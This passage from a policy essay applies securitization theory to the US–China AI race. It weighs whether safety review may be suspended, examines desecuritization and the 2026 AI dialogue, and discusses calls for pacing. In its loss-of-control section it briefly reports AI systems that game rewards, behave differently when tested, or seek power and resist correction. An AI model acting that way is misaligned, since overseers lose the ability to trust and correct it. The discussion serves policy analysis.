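Sears wanted the story of saving humanity to prevail over the story of saving the nation, but Hobson and Corry (2023) see dangers in it. In *Existential security*, they argue that calling humanity endangered is itself a securitizing move, and that someone always has to decide who counts as humanity and what protecting it requires. Governments have excluded whole peoples from humanity by calling them savages, and have often justified wars and interventions as protecting human life. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests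 posing as humanity", pursued by a global security elite within the existing hierarchy of states.

Sears had seen part of the problem. In reflections that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work obscured differences between communities that may fear different things.

Hobson and Corry also doubt that the language of national security can be extended to all of humanity. Wæver derived its grammar from how sovereign states had come to talk about survival, and it assumes an enemy and a sovereign who decides on exceptions. Extending it to everyone seems to require something like a world state. Doing so may also merge threats with risks, which are far more numerous. If governments treat every risk as an emergency, exceptional powers can spread without limit. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*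 (2019), which considers worldwide surveillance and preemptive policing as protection against someone using a devastating technology.

### Whether the humanity claim suspends deliberation

The three questions that identify a race claim apply here too. Suppose a scientist tells a government that any system trained beyond a certain size may kill everyone, that nobody will get a second chance, and that officials must seize the large data centers tonight without a court order. This is as complete a securitizing move as Aschenbrenner's. It would make engineers who think the danger is exaggerated look like a danger to humanity, just as race rhetoric makes cautious engineers look like a danger to the nation.

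The scientist would not ask anyone to skip a safety test, which is an important difference, but other rules would be at risk: a company's right to appeal, researchers' freedom to publish, a legislature's right to decide how much risk the benefits are worth, and a country's right to refuse inspectors. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that many scholars associate the security framing of climate change with stronger executives, secrecy and suspended individual rights, although governments would be using it for a cause that those scholars might share. The critic of Aschenbrenner preferred a claim on behalf of humanity and acknowledged that it might also close off ordinary ways of governing AI, but expected the effect to be much weaker.

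Public claims about AI and humanity have mostly not called for extraordinary measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found no such calls in the scientists' three statements, which asked governments to address AI within ordinary policy. The heads of AI companies who called for a slowdown in September 2026 wanted time for regulation to catch up, which would give legislators more time to deliberate. A temporary halt to training the largest systems would also directly affect only a few companies, and far fewer people than a lockdown or a rapid end to fossil fuels would.

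Emergency powers meant to control AI permanently would be harder to end than powers meant to win a race. A race has an imagined finish, so people can at least ask a government that claims emergency powers to win it when it will have won. The knowledge and chips needed to build dangerous AI will not disappear, so an authority created to prevent its development could claim to be needed forever. If a pause had an expiry date, its supporters would have to argue for it again to extend it, but developers would also know how long to wait.

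Baruch insisted on the veto clause so that no great power could block its own punishment, since otherwise the worst offender could disable the control system. But in 1946 the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. To Soviet officials, a rule made on behalf of all humanity would have let their rival's friends vote for sanctions against them and left them no lawful way to refuse.

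## The argument for suspending safety review, premise by premise

If governments can't agree to hold back together, as they couldn't in 1946, the leaders of one of them may conclude that they have to reach superintelligence first and that safety review is a luxury. Securitization theory describes how they might persuade a legislature of this, but it doesn't help the legislators decide whether the leaders are right. Floyd objects in *Symposium introduction* that scholars of security have no systematic theory for telling justified securitizations from unjustified ones. The criminologist Ian Loader, responding to her there, agrees that studies of securitization usually imply that a threat is inflated and the response excessive, but rarely give grounds for saying so. A scholar could show that a race claim follows the grammar of security and enriches a contractor without ever checking how far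 behind the rival is.

At its strongest, the argument for suspending safety review has five premises:

1. A rival is close.
2. Its arriving first would be a disaster beyond repair.
3. Going faster would prevent that.
4. Safety review costs time that decides the outcome.
5. Nothing less drastic would do.

A speaker who is right about China's progress can still be wrong about the tests, so each premise needs its own evidence.

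### How close the rival is

*US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart. Estimates in months are less alarming. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, on which every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a newer Chinese model did significantly worse than the latest frontier models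 on early tests of hacking skill by British and American government testers.

A small difference in scores and a lag of seven months can both be correct. The score difference measures how similarly two models perform on a set of tests, and the lag measures how long the follower took to reach the leader's earlier performance. The lag also depends on how analysts calculate it, because companies release models weeks or months apart and a follower's model rarely matches an earlier one exactly. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that analysts can compare the follower's model with the next better model, the next worse one, or a smooth curve, and that the first two methods misstate the gap in opposite directions.

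None of these figures measures how close either country is to superintelligence, which is the goal of the race in this argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think it far from clear that China is in that race. They see neither the secrecy of the nuclear arms race nor any public sign that Beijing is trying to get there before the United States. But a government with a secret plan wouldn't announce it, and they cite an October 2025 news story reporting that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A country seven months behind could also decide to race later. Rendall and colleagues accept this and fear that American race rhetoric could cause it.

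American officials have misjudged a rival's progress before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led officials to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was smaller still. The United States was ahead, and it went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles.

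The fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and the German army started a uranium project the following year. In 1942, however, the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to research on a reactor. In November 1944, American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around that time because its original purpose no longer existed. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

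Officials have also underestimated threats. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic test was mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. Legislators therefore can't discount every warning. But in both false alarms the programme continued after the evidence that had justified it fell away, which is a reason to decide, before suspending safety review, what evidence would end the suspension.

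The evidence on AI is better than the evidence on Soviet missiles in one respect. DeepSeek published its V4 Pro model, so American testers could examine it directly. Systems that a company or government keeps private are harder to assess, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. The evidence so far supports the claim that China is close in released models, but it doesn't show that China is close to anything decisive.

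### Whether second place would be permanent

The best support for the premise that a rival's victory could not be undone is the possibility that AI speeds up research of every kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without neutralizing their nuclear weapons, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear deterrent, perhaps by revealing the location of every submarine and mobile launcher, or by providing an impenetrable missile defence. A state with such a monopoly could dictate terms to everyone, and AI surveillance might make its rule impossible to overthrow.

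The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not gain permanent control of the world. A believer in decisive advantage can answer that a bomb doesn't design better bombs, while a superintelligence could accelerate all later military research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, described by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

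Sceptics doubt that this speed would carry over to armies, because new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. These are strong reasons to doubt that a short lead would become permanent, but they don't rule it out, and a government that guessed wrong might have no chance to correct its mistake. Irreversible loss therefore seems possible but unproven, and the argument should treat it as a probability, although race rhetoric usually treats it as certain.

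The possibility of losing control of AI changes the comparison. An AI that pursued unintended goals and resisted correction would be a disaster whoever built it. Developers train systems partly by rewarding behaviour they want, but they learn little from this about why a system behaves that way. Rendall and colleagues cite current systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward. They also cite systems that can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Nobody knows how far such problems would grow. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

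Legislators then have to decide whether a rival's victory would be worse than their own side winning with an unreviewed system. People who want to race reply that a careless rival would create the same danger of losing control, so the more careful side should win. This is a good reason for the careful side to stay ahead by other means, but a poor reason to suspend safety review, because review is much of what makes that side more careful.

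### Whether speed would prevent it

American companies have stayed at the frontier since 2023 by moving quickly, and a company that stops lets others come closer. A lead might also give the leader time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued. These are the main reasons to expect speed to help, and both assume that the leader keeps what it builds.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, so a developer that had put off its safety work until just before the breakthrough would have very little time to do it. Theft would be worse if the developer had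 skipped its safety reviews, because the rival would acquire a system that nobody had checked for faults.

A government could sensibly respond by guarding its models better while racing, but tight security also slows research. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists balancing security against productivity among the problems that have no purely technical fix. If a developer can accept some delay to keep spies out, the claim that it can't accept any to test the system needs a separate defence.

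The other danger is that a rival who expects to lose the race will attack first. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that uncertainty about who is nearing superintelligence could lead either government to consider attacking data centers, and that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were about to reach superintelligence with chips made there.

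Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over a computing project would be extremely dangerous. The United States did not attack China before its first nuclear test in 1964. But it did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

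The more convincingly advocates of racing claim that second place means ruin, the more reason a rival has to sabotage the leader. If the rival doesn't believe the claim, it is less likely to attack, but also less likely to make the all-out effort that advocates say they have to beat. The rival may also respond by speeding up, as each government seems to have done over chips. So speed would probably preserve a lead against a rival that neither steals nor attacks, but it gives much weaker protection against one as ruthless as race rhetoric describes.

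### What a review costs

The claim that review uses up decisive time can be tested with arithmetic. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, or about 17 weeks, and reviews each major system for six weeks. One review leaves about 11 weeks, a second leaves about 5, and a third uses up the rest. If getting from today's systems to a decisive one takes three reviews, the leader loses its whole lead.

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have lagged the best closed ones by that much on average since January 2026. Some open models are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the figure does not measure a gap between countries. The table varies the lead and keeps the review at six weeks, which is itself only an example.

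| Lead | What the figure measures | Left after one review | Left after three | Reviews that use up the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Open against closed models in 2026; also the smallest US–China gap since 2023 | 11 weeks | Nothing | 3 |
| 7 months | Average US–China gap since 2023 | 24 weeks | 12 weeks | About 5 |
| 8 months | CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 weeks | 17 weeks | About 6 |
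| 14 months | Largest US–China gap since 2023 | 55 weeks | 43 weeks | About 10 |

Even the four-month figure depends on how Epoch AI measures the gap in time. The gap is 8 points on its index, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. The gap therefore leaves room for three reviews if it is four months long, or five if it is seven.

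The arithmetic also assumes that a review delays everything by its full length. Developers can test one system while they design the next, so the real delay may be much shorter. Let *L* be the lead, *n* the number of reviews, *r* the length of each, and *d* the fraction of each review that delays progress. The remaining lead is *L* − *d* × *n* × *r*. If half of each review overlaps with other work, three six-week reviews delay progress by nine weeks, and a 17-week lead shrinks to eight. A review that only postpones a release delays the developer's own research even less, because its staff can keep using the system. A review that halts training causes a delay closer to its full length.

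The time Chinese companies spend testing and registering chatbots offsets time that American developers spend on review. Skipping a review can also slow a leader down, because an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI paused training, can cause a longer delay than the review that might have caught the problem.

A serious reply is that a review may find a fault that takes months to repair, so six weeks is not an upper limit. A long review can also use up a short lead even if it finds no fault. In the example of the three governments, a full review would have finished after the predicted breakthrough, but the president had not established that this would be decisive.

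A lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough to turn a powerful system into an advantage the rival can't undo. Suppose that takes three months, and a safety review takes between one and two. A leader with a four-month lead would succeed without a review and fall short after one. With a seven-month lead, it could complete two reviews and still have enough time. But if building the weapons and defences took six months, a four-month lead would be too short even without a review. A review changes the outcome only when the lead is long enough but the review would make it too short. An official who wants a waiver ought to explain why the country is in that position.

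Aschenbrenner's standard doesn't support the official's argument. He thought a lead of a year or more would leave room for extra safety work, and only the 14-month gap in the table is that long. By the other figures, the United States lacks the lead that was supposed to allow for caution later.

### Whether anything milder would do

Even if the delay matters, legislators could shorten the review, run it alongside other work, or limit it to the most dangerous abilities. Or they could try to lengthen the lead by tightening chip controls, guarding trained models, or increasing the supply of chips and researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends several such measures, including more domestic chip factories and easier immigration for AI scientists. It also proposes deterrence by sabotage. If that works, nobody needs to win the race to be safe.

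The best answer is that these measures are too slow. A chip factory takes years to build, whereas a waiver takes effect at once. Chip controls have also given China a reason to make its own chips. Agreements are difficult for another reason: a 2020 survey found 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries, and some of the developers dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no agreement about large data centers would prevent.

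This is a fair case against relying on agreements alone, but it also weakens the case for racing. If 72 projects exist, getting ahead of China doesn't remove the danger from the other 71, and the leader would have to keep hurrying or stop everyone else by force. The slowness of factories doesn't count against a shorter review either, because a shorter review takes effect as quickly as a waiver. To show that nothing milder would work, an official would need to show that even a two-week review, or one that overlapped with training, would lose the race. Few leads are short enough for two weeks to matter and also long enough to give a permanent advantage.

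The premises are hard to hold together because they depend on the length of the lead in different ways. When the lead is short, each week of review matters more, but the winner has less time to turn AI into lasting power and a thief has less ground to make up. A long lead is more likely to be decisive, but it also leaves more time for review. The argument works best when the lead is just long enough to be decisive but too short to allow six weeks of review. Such a situation may arise, but officials would need good evidence to know they were in it.

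### When a securitizing move is justified

Wæver generally preferred normal politics because of what he called, in a line Floyd quotes, the "inevitable negative effects" of any securitization. Floyd agrees that the harms are serious. In *The Morality of Security*, she names lost civil liberties, more police power, suspicion of whole groups and weaker democracy. But she thinks extraordinary measures are sometimes right, for example against a lethal infectious disease, and she wants criteria for identifying those cases. She takes most of them from the just war tradition, which has long tried to limit both when governments may fight and how.

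Floyd's theory covers measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily consider unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they involve. Skipping a software test isn't violent, and in many cases it would fall outside her theory. Skipping the review of a system that might kill thousands of people, or escape control, fits better because it imposes a grave risk on people who never agreed to it. She sets five conditions for starting a securitization:

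- There must be an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something, with a sufficiently high probability.
- That thing must be worth saving. A political order, for example, has to meet its people's basic needs and respect those of outsiders.
- The actor must sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from that threat.
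- Securitization must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

The first condition applies to the claims that a rival is close and that its victory would be permanent. Rataj, in a student thesis, explains that Floyd separates real threats from perceived ones by examining an adversary's intentions and capabilities, and by comparing "what they say with what they do". China trails by months in capability. The public record shows that its government wants leading AI industries and stronger armed forces, but there is much less evidence that it plans to use superintelligence to subjugate other countries. This is a strong reason for vigilance, but it does not amount to a probable threat to American survival.

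The German bomb program shows how demanding the condition is. The scientists who warned Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 had good evidence and were right to be afraid, yet Germany never came close to a bomb. Floyd requires the threat to be objective, though she judges the prospects of success by the evidence available at the time. Officials in 1939 could act only on that evidence, as can officials who assess Chinese laboratories. They should therefore keep checking whether the threat is real and end the securitization if it is not. Floyd requires actors to end a just securitization once they have neutralized the threat, and an unjust one immediately.

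Rosenberg distinguishes people who knowingly exaggerate a threat from people who emphasize one they believe in. Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, later admitted that rhetoric about communism sometimes had to be "clearer than truth". Rendall and colleagues suspect that the AI race involves both kinds of speaker, and they compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers. Conduct is the best evidence of whether speakers believe what they say, and the approval of chip sales to China gives reason to doubt some officials' sincerity.

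Proportion can be written as a comparison. Suspending review is worthwhile only if

*a* × *R* > *b* × *C*

where *a* is the fall in the chance that the rival wins, *R* is the harm if it does, *b* is the rise in the chance of losing control, and *C* is the harm of that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dropping reviews cuts the rival's chance of winning from 30 to 25 per cent and raises the chance of losing control from 5 to 8 per cent. If the two disasters are equally bad, the waiver passes, by 5 to 3. If losing control is twice as bad, because it would endanger every country including the winner, it fails by 6 to 5. Other harms of skipping review, such as accidents that fall short of losing control, would count against it as well.

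Nobody knows the real values, and suspending safety review makes *b* harder to estimate, because review is how developers find out how likely a system is to misbehave, which is a large part of *b*. A government that suspends review because it judges the risk worth taking gives up its best way to learn how large the risk is. The same problem affects another of Floyd's rules, that once a securitization has begun, its measures must do less harm to the thing they protect than abandoning them would.

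Floyd's last condition matches the claims that speed would work and that nothing milder would. A waiver must offer a better chance of protecting the country than shorter reviews, stronger security or chip controls would, though it need not guarantee victory. So far, advocates of the race have mostly compared it with doing nothing. Some go further and say that the country must drop its safeguards. This is a stronger claim, because meeting Floyd's conditions only permits an actor to securitize. In *When is securitization morally required*, securitization is obligatory only if it is also a last resort.

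Loader doubts that anyone in an emergency would work through such a list. Gathering evidence and comparing alternatives takes time, and a securitizing actor insists there is none. Speakers may also deny that they are securitizing anything and so refuse the test. Floyd replies that emergencies often leave some time for thought. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first advice that people with coronavirus symptoms should stay at home and the law that imposed a lockdown. She also thinks the just war tradition has made leaders explain themselves because the public already knew its principles when a war approached.

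Her reply works fairly well for AI. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and a legislature could decide long before a crisis what evidence of a rival's progress would justify a waiver and which tests nobody may skip. The objection has more force when a president announces a breakthrough and gives other governments ten days to object, though that is still enough time for them to ask how he knows.

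While the evidence is this weak, Wæver's approach and Floyd's would both keep safety review in place. They would differ if investigators found that a hostile government was weeks from having a system that could disable other countries' defences, and the only available review would take longer than the remaining lead. Wæver would still give heavy weight to the damage to democratic politics. Floyd would permit suspending that review alone, if the other conditions held and the suspension ended with the threat.

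## Can AI competition be returned to ordinary politics?

A legislature that suspends safety review has to restore it at some point, and one that refuses will face the same request the next time a rival announces a breakthrough. Both have reason to want what the Copenhagen School calls desecuritization, moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into normal politics. Countries can remain rivals without treating their competition as an emergency. The United States and the European Union fought for 17 years over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, using trade panels and retaliatory tariffs, but neither claimed that the other's airliners threatened its survival.

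### Wæver's three options

In an essay of 2000 on the European Union as a security actor, Wæver listed three options for people who want less securitization:

- They can avoid speaking of an issue as a matter of security in the first place.
- If they do treat it as one, they can keep their responses in forms that don't set off security dilemmas and other spirals.
- They can move the issue back into normal politics.

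A minister who wants more computing power for hospitals can ask for it without mentioning China. A government that already fears Chinese military AI can guard its own trained models, which threatens nobody, instead of preparing to sabotage Chinese data centers. Legislators who once waived a safety test can repeal the waiver and resume debating how long the test should take. Only the repeal is desecuritization in the strict sense. The government that guards its models still believes it faces a mortal threat but has chosen a less provocative response.

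It is hard to argue for the repeal without reviving the fear behind the waiver. Suppose a president announces that China's AI does not threaten the country's survival. Reporters ask how he knows, his opponents cite an intelligence report about Chinese drones, and for a week everyone debates the threat he meant to dismiss. A person can release a friend from a promise by saying so, but nobody can end a securitization that way. In his 2006 article "No Way Out", Andreas Behnke argued that declaring something no longer a threat still uses the language of threat, so a securitized issue can only wither away as people stop raising it.

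Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, argues that the concept of securitization depends on the concept of desecuritization. She uses the philosopher Jacques Derrida's notion of a supplement, something that looks like an optional extra but that the main idea depends on. Securitization means leaving normal politics, so defining it requires some idea of what returning would be.

Behnke's title, "No Way Out", is too pessimistic for practical purposes, because people can discuss AI without discussing survival. The president could say nothing about the threat and send a testing bill to a committee, where members would argue about costs, liability and jobs. If that lasted long enough, the claim that survival is at stake would start to sound dated. But it would be hard to tell when this had happened, because the main evidence would be that people had stopped making the claim.

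### Hansen's four forms

Researchers have applied the word "desecuritization" to very different events. Hansen sorts their uses into four forms.

| Form | What happens | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | Rivals accept that the other is there to stay, and security talk slowly softens | Détente in Europe | The old claim can return |
| Replacement | One threat recedes as another takes its place | The United States and China in the 1970s, drawn together by fear of the Soviet Union | There may be as much securitization as before |
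| Rearticulation | Someone offers a political solution to the grievance behind the threat | Mikhail Gorbachev's 1987 Murmansk proposals for Arctic cooperation | The other side has to take up the offer |
| Silencing | People stop treating the issue as a public matter at all | Women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war | Those who are harmed can't get a hearing |

Hansen cites studies of the Arctic and Sierra Leone cases. Gorbachev offered the Arctic states scientific, environmental and shipping cooperation in a region that both blocs had treated mainly as a military zone. In Sierra Leone, officials regarded male ex-fighters as a danger and ran programmes to disarm and resettle them. According to Megan MacKenzie, they treated the women's return to civilian life as a family matter, and many women got little help. The women's return was no longer treated as a security issue, but it was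 not part of normal politics either, because nobody was debating it.

### Détente, step by step

Wæver developed much of his thinking about desecuritization while studying West German Social Democrats, who had tried to change Eastern Europe by reassuring its rulers. Until the late 1960s, West Germany refused to recognize East Germany and generally broke off relations with governments that did. East German leaders could therefore claim, with some justice, that West Germany wanted their state to disappear, and they could treat private letters from relatives in the West as part of that plan.

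In 1963 Egon Bahr, an aide to the future chancellor Willy Brandt, proposed "change through rapprochement". He reasoned that the East German government would loosen its grip only when it felt safe. Between 1970 and 1972 Brandt's government signed treaties with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany that accepted the existing borders. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which combined respect for those borders with promises on trade, travel and human rights. Two years later, dissidents in Czechoslovakia cited those promises in their manifesto, Charter 77. Their government still persecuted them, but doing so now breached a document it had signed.

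Washington and Moscow remained armed in the meantime, capping their long-range missile launchers in 1972 but keeping thousands of warheads. They also agreed on rules for warships that met at sea, adding to the hotline they had set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. These arrangements fit Wæver's advice about avoiding spirals, because they made accidents less likely while each government still regarded the other as dangerous. The treaties on borders and travel went further by turning questions of survival into administrative matters.

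Détente between the superpowers did not last. In the 1976 presidential campaign Gerald Ford, under attack from his own party's right, stopped using the word. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on a new arms treaty. But trade and family visits between the two Germanys continued through the 1980s. Détente held up better where it rested on practical arrangements such as permits, loans and train timetables than where it depended on what leaders were willing to say about each other.

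### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have made a few attempts to stabilize their competition in AI. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes the first ones, which he oversaw as President Biden's national security adviser. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risk, without significant results. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping stated that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few reasonable people would dispute this, but the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere and China did not want to be seen breaking with Russia.

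The second Trump administration resumed the talks in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange on AI as part of their trade consultations. Days later, when Xi visited Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Both official texts, which appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese.

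Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had accepted "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term.

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped to use the next round to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Chinese state media's account that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate against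 AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

That understanding is thinner than Biden's sentence on nuclear weapons. No written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough. A general who clicks "approve" on a list of targets drawn up by a machine is involved to some degree. The incident channel had similar gaps in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*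 (2026), no public statement named the people who would staff it or described what would follow an alert.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says both sides had formally confirmed 27 November as the date of the next exchange. It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Neither a meeting nor a cancellation was widely reported, and no outcome was public in the first days of December.

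The dialogue has so far produced one round of talks, a channel that may or may not be working, and some unwritten or very general agreement on human control. This is early stabilization at best. The dialogue's one advantage over the Geneva talks is that a treasury secretary and a vice premier run it alongside negotiations on tariffs and rare earths, as part of ordinary business between the two governments. But this also means a dispute over chips can delay talks on safety.

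The quarrel over chips is getting worse. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain" (Anews, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Brandt's treaties worked because they settled the issue the two sides feared most, the borders. But the AI dialogue does not address the US government's greatest fear, Chinese military use of American technology, or the Chinese government's, an American attempt to stop China's development.

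### The calls for pacing

Some people in the industry have tried to calm the race in a different way, by asking everyone in it to slow down. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) both argue for developing the most advanced AI at a deliberate pace. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

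These appeals reject the conclusion of race rhetoric that a rival's progress is a reason to drop restraints. Yet they ask for attention because AI is dangerous, and Amodei's warning that AI has begun to improve itself "across the industry" implies a point after which control will be harder. Judged by the three questions that identify a securitizing move, his essay comes close to setting a deadline but is further from asking for a rule to be broken. A company can admit embedded evaluators, who would add safety review, without anyone's permission. Coordinating on pace would probably require an exemption from competition law, which ordinarily forbids rival firms to agree to limit what they produce. Lawmakers could grant that exemption by ordinary statute after hearings.

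The calls for pacing are better described as what Hansen calls replacement than as a return to normal politics. AI replaces the rival company or country as the main threat, and the rival becomes a partner whose cooperation everyone needs, much as fear of the Soviet Union helped bring the United States and China together in the 1970s. The replacement is incomplete for Amodei, who has also warned that China could overtake the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Someone with both fears will want to slow down only as much as the American lead over China allows.

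Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement addressed to Trump and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has moved further. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that humanity might not keep control of superintelligence and should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, reposted it and wrote that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". Her demand uses the urgency of race rhetoric to argue for slowing down, though she addressed it to Congress, which can hold hearings before it acts.

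Neither government accepted the call to slow down. Washington rejected it by appealing to the AI race. ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) reports that in the same week China's foreign ministry disputed the American companies' case for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic". Beijing may have suspected that a general halt would favor whoever was ahead, as Soviet officials suspected of the Baruch Plan. The ministry's warning was itself an attempt at desecuritization, because it told people to stop talking about AI as a catastrophe. Two months later, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

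Industry leaders had also asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards, and an official dialogue followed within a fortnight of Amodei's essay. The essay deserves at most a small share of the credit, because Bessent's talks with He continued earlier trade negotiations and would probably have touched on AI anyway.

### Dropping the word "race"

Other proposals concern the language used to describe AI competition. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of a race does harm in three ways. It hides how much AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source code that cross borders. It makes speed the priority, so companies and governments exchange less information and put off work on shared risks. And it leads each government to see the other's precautions as attacks.

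Xiao's most original point is that an AI accident could be mistaken for an attack. AI systems can fail through bad data, faulty design or unexpected interactions with each other, and such a failure may look deliberate from outside. There is less doubt about whether an adversary's missile launch is deliberate. If an American system malfunctioned and disrupted a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether they were under attack, and they would be more likely to decide that they were if they had heard for years that they were in a race for survival.

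Xiao thinks sweeping agreements are unrealistic and instead suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises that rehearse an AI failure, talks about terminology, and ways to communicate after an incident. The model is the Cold War hotline. The two governments have now agreed to a version of the incident channel, and Bessent has promised the exchange on testing. Talks about terminology would also be useful, because the governments have not settled on a name for the dialogue and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security.

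Xiao also wants governments to separate risk management from the competition over capabilities, which is difficult. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid evaluates the model's safety but also measures its usefulness as a weapon, so neither government will readily show the other its results.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("the dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), would keep the race and change its kind. They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and propose to speak of a "geopolitical innovation race". They think an arms race differs from what the papers describe in four respects:

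- An arms race has a winner and a loser, whereas countries can also gain from each other's AI research.
- States in an arms race act as single units, whereas AI comes from networks of companies, universities and ministries.
- Governments want growth and prestige from AI as well as security.
- AI would have to be a weapon, and the papers describe it much more often as a general technology. Chinese documents do sometimes mention AI weapons, such as "killer bees".

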